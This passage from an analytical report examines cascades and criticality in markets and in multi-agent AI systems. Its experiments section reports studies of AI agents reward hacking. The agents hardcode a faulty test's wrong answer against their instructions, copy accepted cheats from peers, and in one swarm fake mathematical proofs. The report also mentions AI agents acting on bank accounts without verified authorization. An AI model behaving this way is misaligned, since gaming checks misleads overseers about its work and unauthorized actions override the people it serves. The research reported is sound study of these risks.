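Even a correct R of 0.8 could come from investors splitting their orders rather than reacting to one another. Large investors usually split an order into many smaller ones to avoid moving the price. If every investor split each order into five and nobody reacted to anyone else, four out of five orders would follow from an earlier decision, and a Hawkes process could fit their times with an R of about 0.8. Yet no sequence could continue beyond its fifth order. Filimonov and Sornette themselves list order splitting, along with herding, among the processes that R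 measures.

Order splitting affects estimates from mid-price changes less directly, since many small orders don't move the mid-price. But the 2012 model treats rises and falls alike, whatever their size. A long chain of price changes may therefore cancel out and leave the price almost unchanged, unlike a cascade of forced sales.

### Whether automation moved it

The two main positions support different parts of the argument about agents. If R was already 1 in 1998, a market can stay near its critical point, as premise 3 requires, but high-frequency trading did not bring it there. If R rose to 0.8 as algorithms spread, the algorithms may have lengthened chains of reactions, which would fit premise 4, but the market remained well short of its critical point.

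Comparing earlier and later years cannot show whether automation increased the share of activity triggered by earlier activity, because the data also became more accurate and markets changed in many other ways as automation spread. In the database that Filimonov and Sornette examined, recorded times before 2009 could be wrong by half a second or more, while later errors were mostly tens of milliseconds.

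A better comparison would use an exchange that opened some contracts to faster algorithmic trading months before others. Researchers could estimate R for both groups before and after the change, using equally precise timestamps, a base rate that can vary and a kernel long enough to include slow reactions. If algorithms only made existing reactions faster, the increase in activity after each event would come sooner, but the area under the kernel would stay the same. If they added reactions, the area would grow for the contracts opened early but not for the others.

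Researchers would also need records of who placed each order, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the flash crash. They could then count the pieces of a split order as one event and measure how many orders from other traders each algorithm's order triggers.

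## Experiments on cascades among AI agents

Researchers can seldom tell from market data who reacted to whom. In experiments with language models, they can record everything an agent sees before it acts, and they can introduce a disturbance and compare the outcome with undisturbed runs. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, which provide some direct evidence on premise 4, the claim that AI agents strengthen cascades through their speed, number, dense connections and similarity.

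Errors, choices and cheating spread among the agents, sometimes within a few rounds. This does not show that a system drifts toward its critical point, because strong spread only requires R to be above 1.

### Cheating that agents copy from one another

The clearest evidence of spread concerns reward hacking, which means passing a task by exploiting a flaw in its grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the test's wrong answer for that one input.

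Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Code that had passed the tests was labeled as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied their number.

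| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One cheat had most of the effect. Many of these agents were vulnerable in the sense of Watts's threshold model, since a single failed neighbour was enough to make them fail.

However, some of the cheating in teams was a response to shared instructions rather than to other agents. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before they could have seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

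Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

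Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, and the other 191 were free to do either. On the first problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

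Eleven percent of the 191 agents, or about 21, cheated in the first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 21 had probably not seen a cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, whereas none did in a team of the same size when the record was empty. Much of the early cheating may therefore have been a shared response to a test that no honest agent could pass.

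### Whether these results give a branching ratio

The experiments allow several rough estimates of R for cheating. Each agent in the networks had about 4.5 neighbours who were free to cheat, so R is roughly 4.5 times the chance that an agent copies a cheat it sees. Some of the copying rates in the table come from an experiment in which agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. In some runs, honest agents also posted warnings in the team chat.

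| Evidence | Calculation | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in the networks grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds | cube root of 30/11 | 1.4 |
| 44% cheated with a cheating neighbour, 2% without | 4.5 × 0.42 | 1.9 |
| One cheater among six teammates, no warning: 61 of 80 cheated | 4.5 × 0.76 | 3.4 |
| The same with one warning: 12 of 80 cheated | 4.5 × 0.15 | 0.7 |
| The same with two warnings: 2 of 80 cheated | 4.5 × 0.025 | 0.1 |
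| A second problem in the networks: none of 3,055 agents cheated | | 0 |

These are all rough estimates. The growth rate counts agents who cheated in two consecutive rounds and agents who were responding to the problem rather than to a neighbour. The estimate of 1.9 is probably too high, because agents with one cheating neighbour often had several. The cause is clearer in the warning experiment, but its estimates assume that agents in a network would behave like agents in a small team, and they include some agents who would have cheated without seeing another agent cheat.

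The estimates do show that R depends heavily on the circumstances. Cheating spread on one problem and never began on another. A single warning could move R from well above 1 to below it, and in the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But Vaid chose the problem, the number of neighbours and the warnings in every case. Nothing in the design would push R toward 1 from either side, and a dozen networks are far too few to estimate a distribution of cascade sizes.

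Accounts of real incidents suggest that a cheat can reach many more than six agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to redefine symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

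In such incidents, it is hard to tell whether cheating spread from agent to agent or whether the agents that saw an exploit were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm whose agents exchanged exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read about an exploit may have been the ones most inclined to use it. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw them.

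### Early choices that lock in

A group can also fail without any agent breaking a rule. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had 168,480 agents built on 13 models recommend songs. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Watts and two colleagues let people download unfamiliar songs. The agents acted one after another, and each took three steps.

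1. Look at the titles of 48 newly generated songs and pick four.
2. Read the lyrics of those four and decide whether to recommend each one.
3. Add one to the count of every song recommended, before the next agent begins.

For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds" that all started with counts of zero. In one world, 1,440 agents never saw the counts, so their choices measured each song's own appeal. In eight worlds of 720 agents, the counts were visible but the titles were in random order ("weak influence"). In another eight, the most recommended songs were also listed first ("strong influence"). Because the parallel worlds shared the same songs and model, large differences between them had to come from accidents early in each run.

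Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the songs' shares of recommendations moved away from the independent world. It is the sum over all songs of p × ln(p/q), where p is a song's share in the influenced world and q its share in the independent one. On average, the divergence was about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the difference in the shifts themselves, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations independently, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, while a shift three times as large, to 80% and 20%, gives 0.19, nearly ten times as much.

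For all 13 models, under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did. Among people, popularity came to match independent taste more closely over time. The rank correlation between the two was higher in the second half of the run than in the first in 15 of the 16 human worlds, and under strong influence it rose on average from 0.58 to 0.66. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. Popularity among the models might still have moved closer to independent taste in a longer run.

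More capable models were less susceptible. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. GPT-5 came close to the human value under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. This is some evidence against premise 4, at least for simple tasks, since the newest systems are more capable than any tested. The researchers expect susceptibility on such tasks to decline, but warn that conversation, incentives and social pressure, which their design excluded, could have stronger effects.

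The comparison with humans is only rough because the tasks differed. People in the Music Lab listened to recordings, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked. The agents read lyrics, always tried exactly four songs and made recommendations. Letting the agents choose 12 titles reduced both the divergence and the differences between worlds, although the main patterns remained. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call for a matched experiment with people before anyone attributes the gap to differences between humans and language models.

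"Cascade" also has a different meaning here. Every agent acted once, whatever the others did, so no chain of events could die out or continue, and R is not defined. The experiment is closer to a system with several stable states, in which early chance events determine which one it reaches. To look for a critical point, researchers would have to strengthen the influence in small steps and check whether the differences between worlds suddenly grow at a particular value. This experiment used only three levels of influence.

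### Tipping points in networks

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) did find sharp thresholds in a study of shared conventions, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents playing the naming game, in which pairs of agents choose between two words each round and score if they match. Each agent was a table of probabilities rather than a live language model. The table, extracted earlier from one of four models, gave the chance of choosing each word after any sequence of five recent interactions.

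Once a population had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other word. They measured the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. In a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. An average over the whole population would therefore poorly predict how close it was to tipping, just as the average number of empty cells poorly predicted fires in the planned forest.

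Denser connections had inconsistent effects. Populations of most models agreed on a word sooner when every agent could meet every other, and the sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long. But established conventions were often harder to overturn in the fully connected population. For Phi-4, the median critical mass for replacing the preferred word was 29% in the fully connected population and 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, it was 24% in the fully connected population and 31% with four neighbours. These results support Premise 4, which treats density as a general danger, only for some models and some kinds of disturbance.

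The critical mass is a tipping point, which the researchers approached by adding committed agents themselves. Ordinary agents in their model do not become committed or move to better connected positions, so the population does not tend to drift toward the threshold. In the simulations, some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and a few collapsed only when the whole population was committed.

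### Error avalanches within a single agent

The most direct use of the tools of self-organized criticality is on agents that work alone. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the task state implied by an agent's actions with the true state at every step. In a simulated shop, for example, the true state is the content of the customer database. They weighted the difference over several components to get an error for each step.

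An error avalanche is an unbroken run of steps in which this error stays above a fixed threshold. Its size is the sum of the errors over those steps. If the threshold is 0.3 and the errors in six successive steps are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the avalanche lasts three steps and has size 1.5. It measures how long one agent stays wrong and by how much. It does not spread from one unit to another, as an avalanche in a sandpile does.

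Song and Cai injected stress into 64-step puzzles and found that the rate of collapse rose sharply with the amount of stress. They report an AUROC of 0.979, which means that in a random pair of one collapsed run and one successful run, the collapsed run had been under more stress about 98% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that stress works as a control parameter in these puzzles. But when they used stress that arose naturally in the simulated shop to predict later failures, the AUROC was only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and adding stress improved the prediction only slightly.

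The contrast matters for premise 3 because the researchers could push an agent past the threshold, but there was little sign that the agents' own activity was moving them toward it.

The avalanche sizes were not decisive either. In the shop, a log-normal distribution and a power law with a cutoff both fitted better than a pure power law. A simple two-state model, in which an agent that is wrong tends to stay wrong for a while, also reproduced much of the clustering of errors. The largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the puzzles became longer. This resembles the growth of the cutoff in a critical system, but longer tasks would produce larger avalanches even without a critical point, because an agent that never recovers stays wrong until the task ends.

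Agents in simulated household tasks usually recovered from mistakes. Their estimated probability of leaving a mistaken state was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for leaving a successful one. Although their abstract emphasizes power laws, Song and Cai conclude that the evidence "does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime". Their experiments also don't establish whether errors pass from one agent to another, which the argument about shared systems requires.

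### Power laws in teamwork

Teams of agents produce chains of activity that vary widely in size. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. Each chain began with a claim, such as a proposed solution. Other agents could revise it, contradict it, delegate parts of the work or merge it with other claims. The size of a chain was the number of these events that followed the claim.

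Most chains were short, but the longest had 1,320 events. For chains of at least eight events, a power law with a cutoff fitted the sizes better than a pure power law or a log-normal distribution. The frequency of chains of size S fell as S^(−2.22) before the cutoff.

Venkatesh and Cui conclude that coordination "operates near criticality". They base this on a branching model in which λ, the expected number of new claims from each selected claim, corresponds to R. In that model, cascade sizes vary most widely when λ is near 1. However, they infer the value of λ from the shape of the size distribution rather than measuring it.

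The measured exponent of 2.22 is well above the 3/2 of a critical branching process and also above the 2 of a sweeping pile. Separate fits for delegations, revisions, contradictions and merges, across four kinds of task and four network shapes, gave exponents of 1.82 or more. Venkatesh and Cui also found that claims that had already attracted attention were more likely to attract further work. This preferential attachment could also explain the power law, because it can produce one whether or not λ is near 1.

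The size of the largest chain grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so doubling the team made it about 1.8 times as large. A cutoff in chain size that grows with the system is one sign of criticality. But the researchers also gave larger teams more work, which may be why the chains grew. An experiment that held the workload constant would separate the two explanations.

Hard problems require more steps, so a long chain is not necessarily a failure. The teams had trouble because agents opened new lines of work faster than they combined old ones. Small teams with short chains had about 21 merges for every 100 events that expanded the work, but the longest chains in 512-agent teams had only 7. The runs with the most intense activity failed 68% of the time. When the researchers made agents merge their results whenever this imbalance grew too large, task success improved by 2%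 to 12%, depending on the task and the network. The power law remained after this change, so its presence is weak evidence of whether a team is working well.

### Collapse while R is below 1

A low R does not guarantee safety if agents also compete for capacity. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) models an AI system that must act on each output by a deadline, even if it has not finished checking it. Each unchecked output creates further tasks, which lengthen the queue, so more outputs reach their deadlines unchecked. R counts the new tasks but not the delay they cause for other tasks. If each unchecked output creates one further task on average and the deadline equals the average checking time, the system collapses at an R of about 0.64.

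Van Rooyen programmed this feedback into a real computing pipeline, which solved equations rather than running language models, and raised the load step by step. In eight runs, the pipeline collapsed at 69% to 80% of its capacity. In the run shown in detail, it recovered only after the load had fallen to about 16%. This is the same pattern as in a metastable failure, but van Rooyen points out that it is not self-organized criticality, because nothing drives R toward 1.

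### The missing experiment

These studies test some parts of premise 4 better than others. None varied the agents' speed independently. In the experiments on songs, conventions and teamwork, and in Vaid's networks, every population ran on a single model, so none of them shows whether similar agents spread failures more readily than a mixture would. Vaid's results give a reason to expect a difference, because an agent that never copies cheating would interrupt the chain wherever it sat. In one of Vaid's comparisons, the number of agents by itself mattered little. With an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256, and none of 155 did in teams of seven.

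The larger gap concerns premises 1 to 3, because no experiment let the agents' own optimization change the quantity that determined how far a disturbance would spread. The researchers set that quantity in every case, whether it was the visibility of the counts, the number of committed agents, the injected stress or the warnings.

Such an experiment seems feasible with agents that depend on one another's work and can spend part of a fixed budget on checking what they receive, which serves as their buffer. Each agent would earn a reward for its own finished tasks but lose nothing when its errors spoil another agent's work. After every round, it could change how much it checks. The researchers would plant errors at random and count how many further errors each one directly triggers, compared with otherwise identical runs without the planted error. This would measure R without relying on a power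 law.

Premise 3 predicts that populations that begin with a lot of checking will cut it until R is close to 1. Populations that begin with too little should either add checking until R settles near 1, or collapse, rebuild and start cutting again. If R settled at 0.7, the premise would be wrong for those agents. A comparison group with a fixed amount of checking would show whether the drift in R came from optimization or from something else, such as growing experience with the task.

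The same design could test premise 4 properly. Researchers could run it with one model or a mixture of several, and with few or many connections, and check whether R ends up at a different level.

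## Similar AI agents in financial markets

The experiments on cascades did not settle whether similar agents are more dangerous than a mix of different ones. The question has become pressing in finance because many investors take advice from the same few AI models. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations.

Similar agents can fail together through a common response or through contagion, in which one agent's action triggers the next.

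### The same sell-off from two causes

Suppose 50 agents sell in one afternoon in each of two markets (the numbers are invented). In the first market, all 50 have read the same false news report, and none of them reacts to prices. In the second, ten agents sell because their owners need cash, and each sale lowers the price enough to trigger 0.8 further sales on average, so the expected total is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. The two sell-offs are equally large, but they need different remedies.

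| Remedy | Sales in the common response | Sales in the contagion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Half of the agents switch to a news source without the error | 25 | 50 |
| Larger buffers halve the number of sales that each sale triggers | 50 | 17 |

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on several that tend to make the same choices. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave people worse off overall even if it is more accurate than what each would otherwise use.

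Monoculture makes agents more likely to respond in the same way, but its effect on contagion is harder to predict. If every agent sells once its loss reaches 10%, none will sell at 9%, but all will sell together at 10%. If their limits varied, some would sell earlier, but they would not all sell at once.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), the most detailed study of monoculture among AI advisers, simulates a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Each agent follows four steps.

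1. It forms a view of each share, using an AI model from one of a few providers.
2. It shifts the client's money toward the shares it prefers. It updates this choice only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large price moves.
3. It checks the portfolio every day against automatic risk rules.
4. It trades immediately to bring the portfolio into line.

Two risk rules matter most. Half the agents have a volatility target, which limits how much the portfolio's value can fluctuate. A client with 60% in shares has a target of 12% a year, so if measured volatility rises to 24%, the agent sells half the client's shares. The target is proportional to the client's normal holding of shares, so agents sell about the same fraction for cautious and bold clients at about the same time. The other rule, which 30% of agents have, is to sell half the client's shares once the portfolio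 has fallen 15% from its peak.

Kohli calibrated the model to real data where possible. For price changes with outside causes, the model uses the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks so that calm and turbulent periods stay intact. The providers' market shares match worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. The agents' share of the stock market is unknown, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%.

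In the model, the price drop caused by selling grows with the square root of the amount sold, a pattern researchers have found for large orders in many real markets. If daily volatility is 1%, selling a quarter of a day's trading volume lowers the price by about 0.5%, and selling a full day's volume lowers it by about 1%. Daily trading volume in the model is about 0.4% of the market's value, so agents that manage only 5% of the market could exceed a full day's volume by selling a tenth of their holdings.

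### Two independent decision-makers

Kohli first calculated how many independent investors the agents' views amount to. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)].

Here h is the part of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, set at 0.4. ρ is the part of the models' variation that all of them share, which Kohli set at 0.48 based on earlier trading simulations with language models. H, the sum of the providers' squared market shares, measures market concentration and equals 0.66. The result is about 2.0, which means that however many clients the agents serve, their average view fluctuates about as much as the average view of two independent investors.

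More competition among providers would help only a little. With very many small providers, H would be close to 0, but the result would rise only to 3.5 because the models would still share nearly half of their variation.

### What drives the largest losses

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading lowered the stock index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the agents' share. The agents hardly changed ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

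Tail losses did not rise with the concentration of providers. When one provider served everyone, they were about the same as when every agent had independent views, or slightly lower. Kohli's explanation is that agents usually sell one share to buy another, so shared views crowd clients into the same few shares but cause little selling of the market as a whole. The risk rules do cause market-wide selling, because they respond to the same volatility in the same way whichever AI model an agent uses. Tail losses were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents as with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed clients once a month on staggered dates.

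Concentration did matter when a single provider's model failed. Kohli made one model too pessimistic for five days, as if someone had tampered with its news sources. The index fell by as much as 1.05% when the model served 80% of agents, compared with 0.19% when it served 10%. Having several providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one model, but not from an error they all share.

These sell-offs are mostly common responses. The model also allows contagion, since selling lowers prices and raises volatility, which triggers more selling. If κ is the strength of this feedback, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), so κ corresponds to the branching ratio R. Kohli estimated κ at only 0.06, even in a version where every agent had risk rules, agents managed 20% of the market, and prices fell in proportion to the amount sold. At that value, feedback would make an initial fall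 about 6% larger. The estimate covers only reactions to the previous day's prices, so slower feedback could add to it, but nothing suggests that the simulated market was near a critical point.

### A fragility index

Kohli also proposed an index that a regulator could calculate without seeing any client's account. It multiplies the market's volatility, the sensitivity of prices to selling, and the square root of the typical fluctuation in the agents' combined daily trading, then divides the product by 1 − κ.

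To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies with widely varying settings for five years each, and used the index from the first half of each run to predict the tail loss in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80, where the index explained 56% of the variation in tail loss (a hold-out R² of 0.56). The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none.

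Leaving κ out of the index did not reduce its accuracy, which is further evidence that contagion played a small part. The test is also easier than a real one would be, because the simulations generate prices with the same square-root law that the index uses. Kohli accepts that the formula will need recalibrating once there is data on how real agents trade.

### Making the agents act differently

The remedies that worked in the simulations changed the agents' risk rules and trading, not their opinions.

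| Measure | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no measurable change |
| Views tailored much more to each client | +6% |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' total trading when it becomes unusually heavy | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, the cap and different settings combined | −63% |

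The combination had no measurable cost for clients. It reduced tail losses by 59% to 70% when Kohli changed other assumptions, such as how quickly buyers return. Adding noise to the agents' views was the worst option because it made them trade far more and cost clients up to 2.3% a year without reducing tail losses.

The best single measure depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varied settings reduced tail losses by 65% and slower trading by only 19%. A rise in volatility reaches all agents at once, and slower trading does not change that signal. When every agent instead sold after a 15% loss, slower trading reduced tail losses by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients with different amounts in shares already reach a 15% loss at different times, and spreading out the large sales limits the further losses those sales cause.

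Kohli then replayed real share prices from seven periods of market stress and added the agents. In the 2020 crash, the index of 20 companies fell by 39.7% without agents. Agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined measures, they deepened it by 2.5 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

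The replay uses the actual prices of 2020 as its baseline for a market without the agents' sales. But those prices already reflected selling by real funds with volatility targets. If AI agents replaced such funds instead of adding to them, the extra fall would be smaller.

### What the results owe to the assumptions

Tail losses grow with the square root of the agents' market share largely because price falls follow a square-root law. When Kohli made price falls proportional to sales and gave every agent risk rules, raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% more than tripled the tail loss, from 3.1% to 10.5%. Under the square-root law, the loss would have doubled. The square-root law also prevents runaway selling, because each further sale lowers the price by less than the one before. With proportional price falls, selling would feed on itself without limit above a critical share of the market,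 but Kohli found no such threshold in the calibrated model.

The finding about concentration depends on agents mostly choosing between stocks. If a popular model advised all its users to move into cash, its market share would matter a great deal, as it did when Kohli made one provider's model too pessimistic. The simulated agents are sets of rules, not language models. Other investors appear only through the formula for prices, so nobody anticipates the agents' selling or steps in to buy more than usual. Because no agent changes its risk limits, the simulation can test premise 4 but not the drift in premise 3.

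Evidence on real investors is only beginning to appear. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) used trading records from an American platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted it shifted 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual shares to index funds, which made their portfolios better diversified. A shared adviser can move many people in the same direction to their benefit. But this shift between types of investment doesn't show whether the same people would sell together in a crash.

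### Traders that do not herd

An experiment by Federal Reserve staff seems at first to contradict the worry about AI agents acting alike. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic laboratory study of herding with language models as the traders. The traders act in turn, and each sees what earlier traders did and receives a private hint, usually right, about what an asset is worth. A trader herds by ignoring the hint and following the others.

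The language models herded less than the human traders had and relied mostly on their own hints. They could still herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximize profit in a setting where following others was profitable.

This result is compatible with Kohli's because the experiment gave each trader a separate hint. Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time. If ten agents receive independent hints and each follows its own, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten receive the same hint, the chance is 30%, even though no agent copies another. Agents that never herd can still all sell at once if they interpret the same signal in the same way, as Kohli's agents do with volatility.

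The experiment also differs from the one in which language models followed one another's song recommendations. Choosing a popular song costs nothing extra, but earlier purchases of an asset raise its price, which makes following other buyers less attractive.

Traders can also destabilize a market by anticipating what other traders will do. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and colleagues have studied AI speculators that plan around trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In an earlier model, published in 1990 by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and others, well-informed speculators respond to good news by buying more than it justifies, because they expect the price rise to attract trend followers, who will buy from them later. The price overshoots and then falls back.

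This is contagion, because one group's trades trigger another's, and it requires the groups to be different. Such speculators could easily exploit Kohli's agents by selling as soon as volatility began to rise and buying back after the agents had sold. Kohli acknowledges that traders who anticipate the agents could make the sell-offs smaller or larger. Varied risk settings might make the agents harder to exploit as well as less synchronized, but the simulations did not test this.

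In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) expects AI agents to become good at predicting people while people remain unable to predict the agents. This would make prices harder to interpret and put central banks at a disadvantage when dealing with markets. Brunnermeier proposes keeping some markets separate so that people can fall back on them.

The studies concern different dangers. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy others even when doing so contradicts their own information, Kohli simulated agents that share signals and rules, and Dou, Goldstein and colleagues considered agents that exploit other people's rules. A market whose AI traders rarely copy one another could still have the other two problems.

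### What central bankers expect

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned of a future risk from AI agents that respond alike. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but Breeden (2026) expects that this could change quickly. She added that the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from the ones they were given.

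The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to test this possibility and find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden named three questions for this work: whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether regulators need market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. Kohli's simulations suggest also asking how much the settings of the risk rules should differ between agents.

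Breeden also said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that a person probably cannot approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a possible change of course for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond alike to new information, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt markets. He added that firms did not yet use generative AI widely for autonomous trading, so his warning about herding, like Breeden's, is about a future market. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reported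 that he had also warned about herding in February 2025.

Barr had more direct evidence about bank accounts, where major banks had found AI agents trying to act without being able to verify that customers had authorized them. An agent could also move a customer's deposits automatically when it notices a better interest rate elsewhere or signs that a bank is in trouble. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports Barr's concern that even properly authorized agents could overwhelm the traditional safeguards against a bank run. The banks' findings show that agents are reaching deposits, but not that they have caused or accelerated a run.

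Reuters reports that 87% of respondents to the survey in the Fed's latest financial stability report named AI as a risk to the financial system. The concerns it lists are cyberattacks, complex financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. None of these requires AI agents to behave alike, so the survey is weaker evidence of risk from similar agents than it may appear.

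AI agents could cause a bank run that combines both kinds of failure. If a rival bank raises its interest rate, thousands of agents may move deposits there at once, which is a common response. If those withdrawals make the bank they left look weak, other agents may withdraw too, which is contagion. Such a run would be more harmful than most flash crashes, because a bank that runs out of cash may fail before anyone can reverse the withdrawals.

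*AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報, lists Barr's three proposed safeguards as explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. If customers had to confirm each large transfer themselves, a run could proceed only as fast as they responded. This requirement is compatible with Breeden's doubts about human approval if banks apply it only to the few actions that could endanger them, such as moving most of an account's balance. It would also make agents less convenient, so banks competing for customers who use them would have a reason to weaken the requirement.

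## Early-warning indicators

Safeguards such as confirming every large transfer are a nuisance when no bank run is near, so operators want to know when a cascade is becoming more likely. An early-warning indicator is a statistic that should change before a system collapses. Analysts usually calculate it from the system's ordinary fluctuations, without a detailed model of it.

### Critical slowing down

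The best-known indicators rely on critical slowing down, the ever slower recovery from small disturbances as a system nears certain kinds of instability. Bouchaud explains it with a very simple model. Let x be the deviation of some quantity, such as a firm's output, from its normal level. A pull of strength k brings x back toward zero, while random shocks of strength s keep pushing it away:

dx/dt = −k × x + s × noise

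During a short time dt, the pull reduces the variance (here, the average of x²) by a fraction 2k × dt, and the shocks increase it by s² × dt. The variance settles at s²/(2k), where these effects cancel.

Without new shocks, a deviation shrinks to e^(−k × t) of its original size after time t. The correlation between x at one moment and x a time t later is therefore also e^(−k × t). When t is one time step, this correlation is called the lag-one autocorrelation.

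| Pull k | Variance if s = 1 | Lag-one autocorrelation | Time for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.99 | 69 |

When the recovery rate k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance becomes ten times larger and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. At k = 0, the system loses stability because nothing returns it to equilibrium after a disturbance.

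The same reasoning applies to cascades. If outside events arrive at a steady rate, a surplus of events in one round of triggering produces, on average, R times that surplus in the next, so the lag-one autocorrelation equals R. An R of 0.9 corresponds to a k of about 0.1. In principle, an analyst could watch a system approach R = 1 without knowing which event triggered which. But slow changes in the rate of outside events also raise the autocorrelation, just as they distort Hawkes estimates of R.

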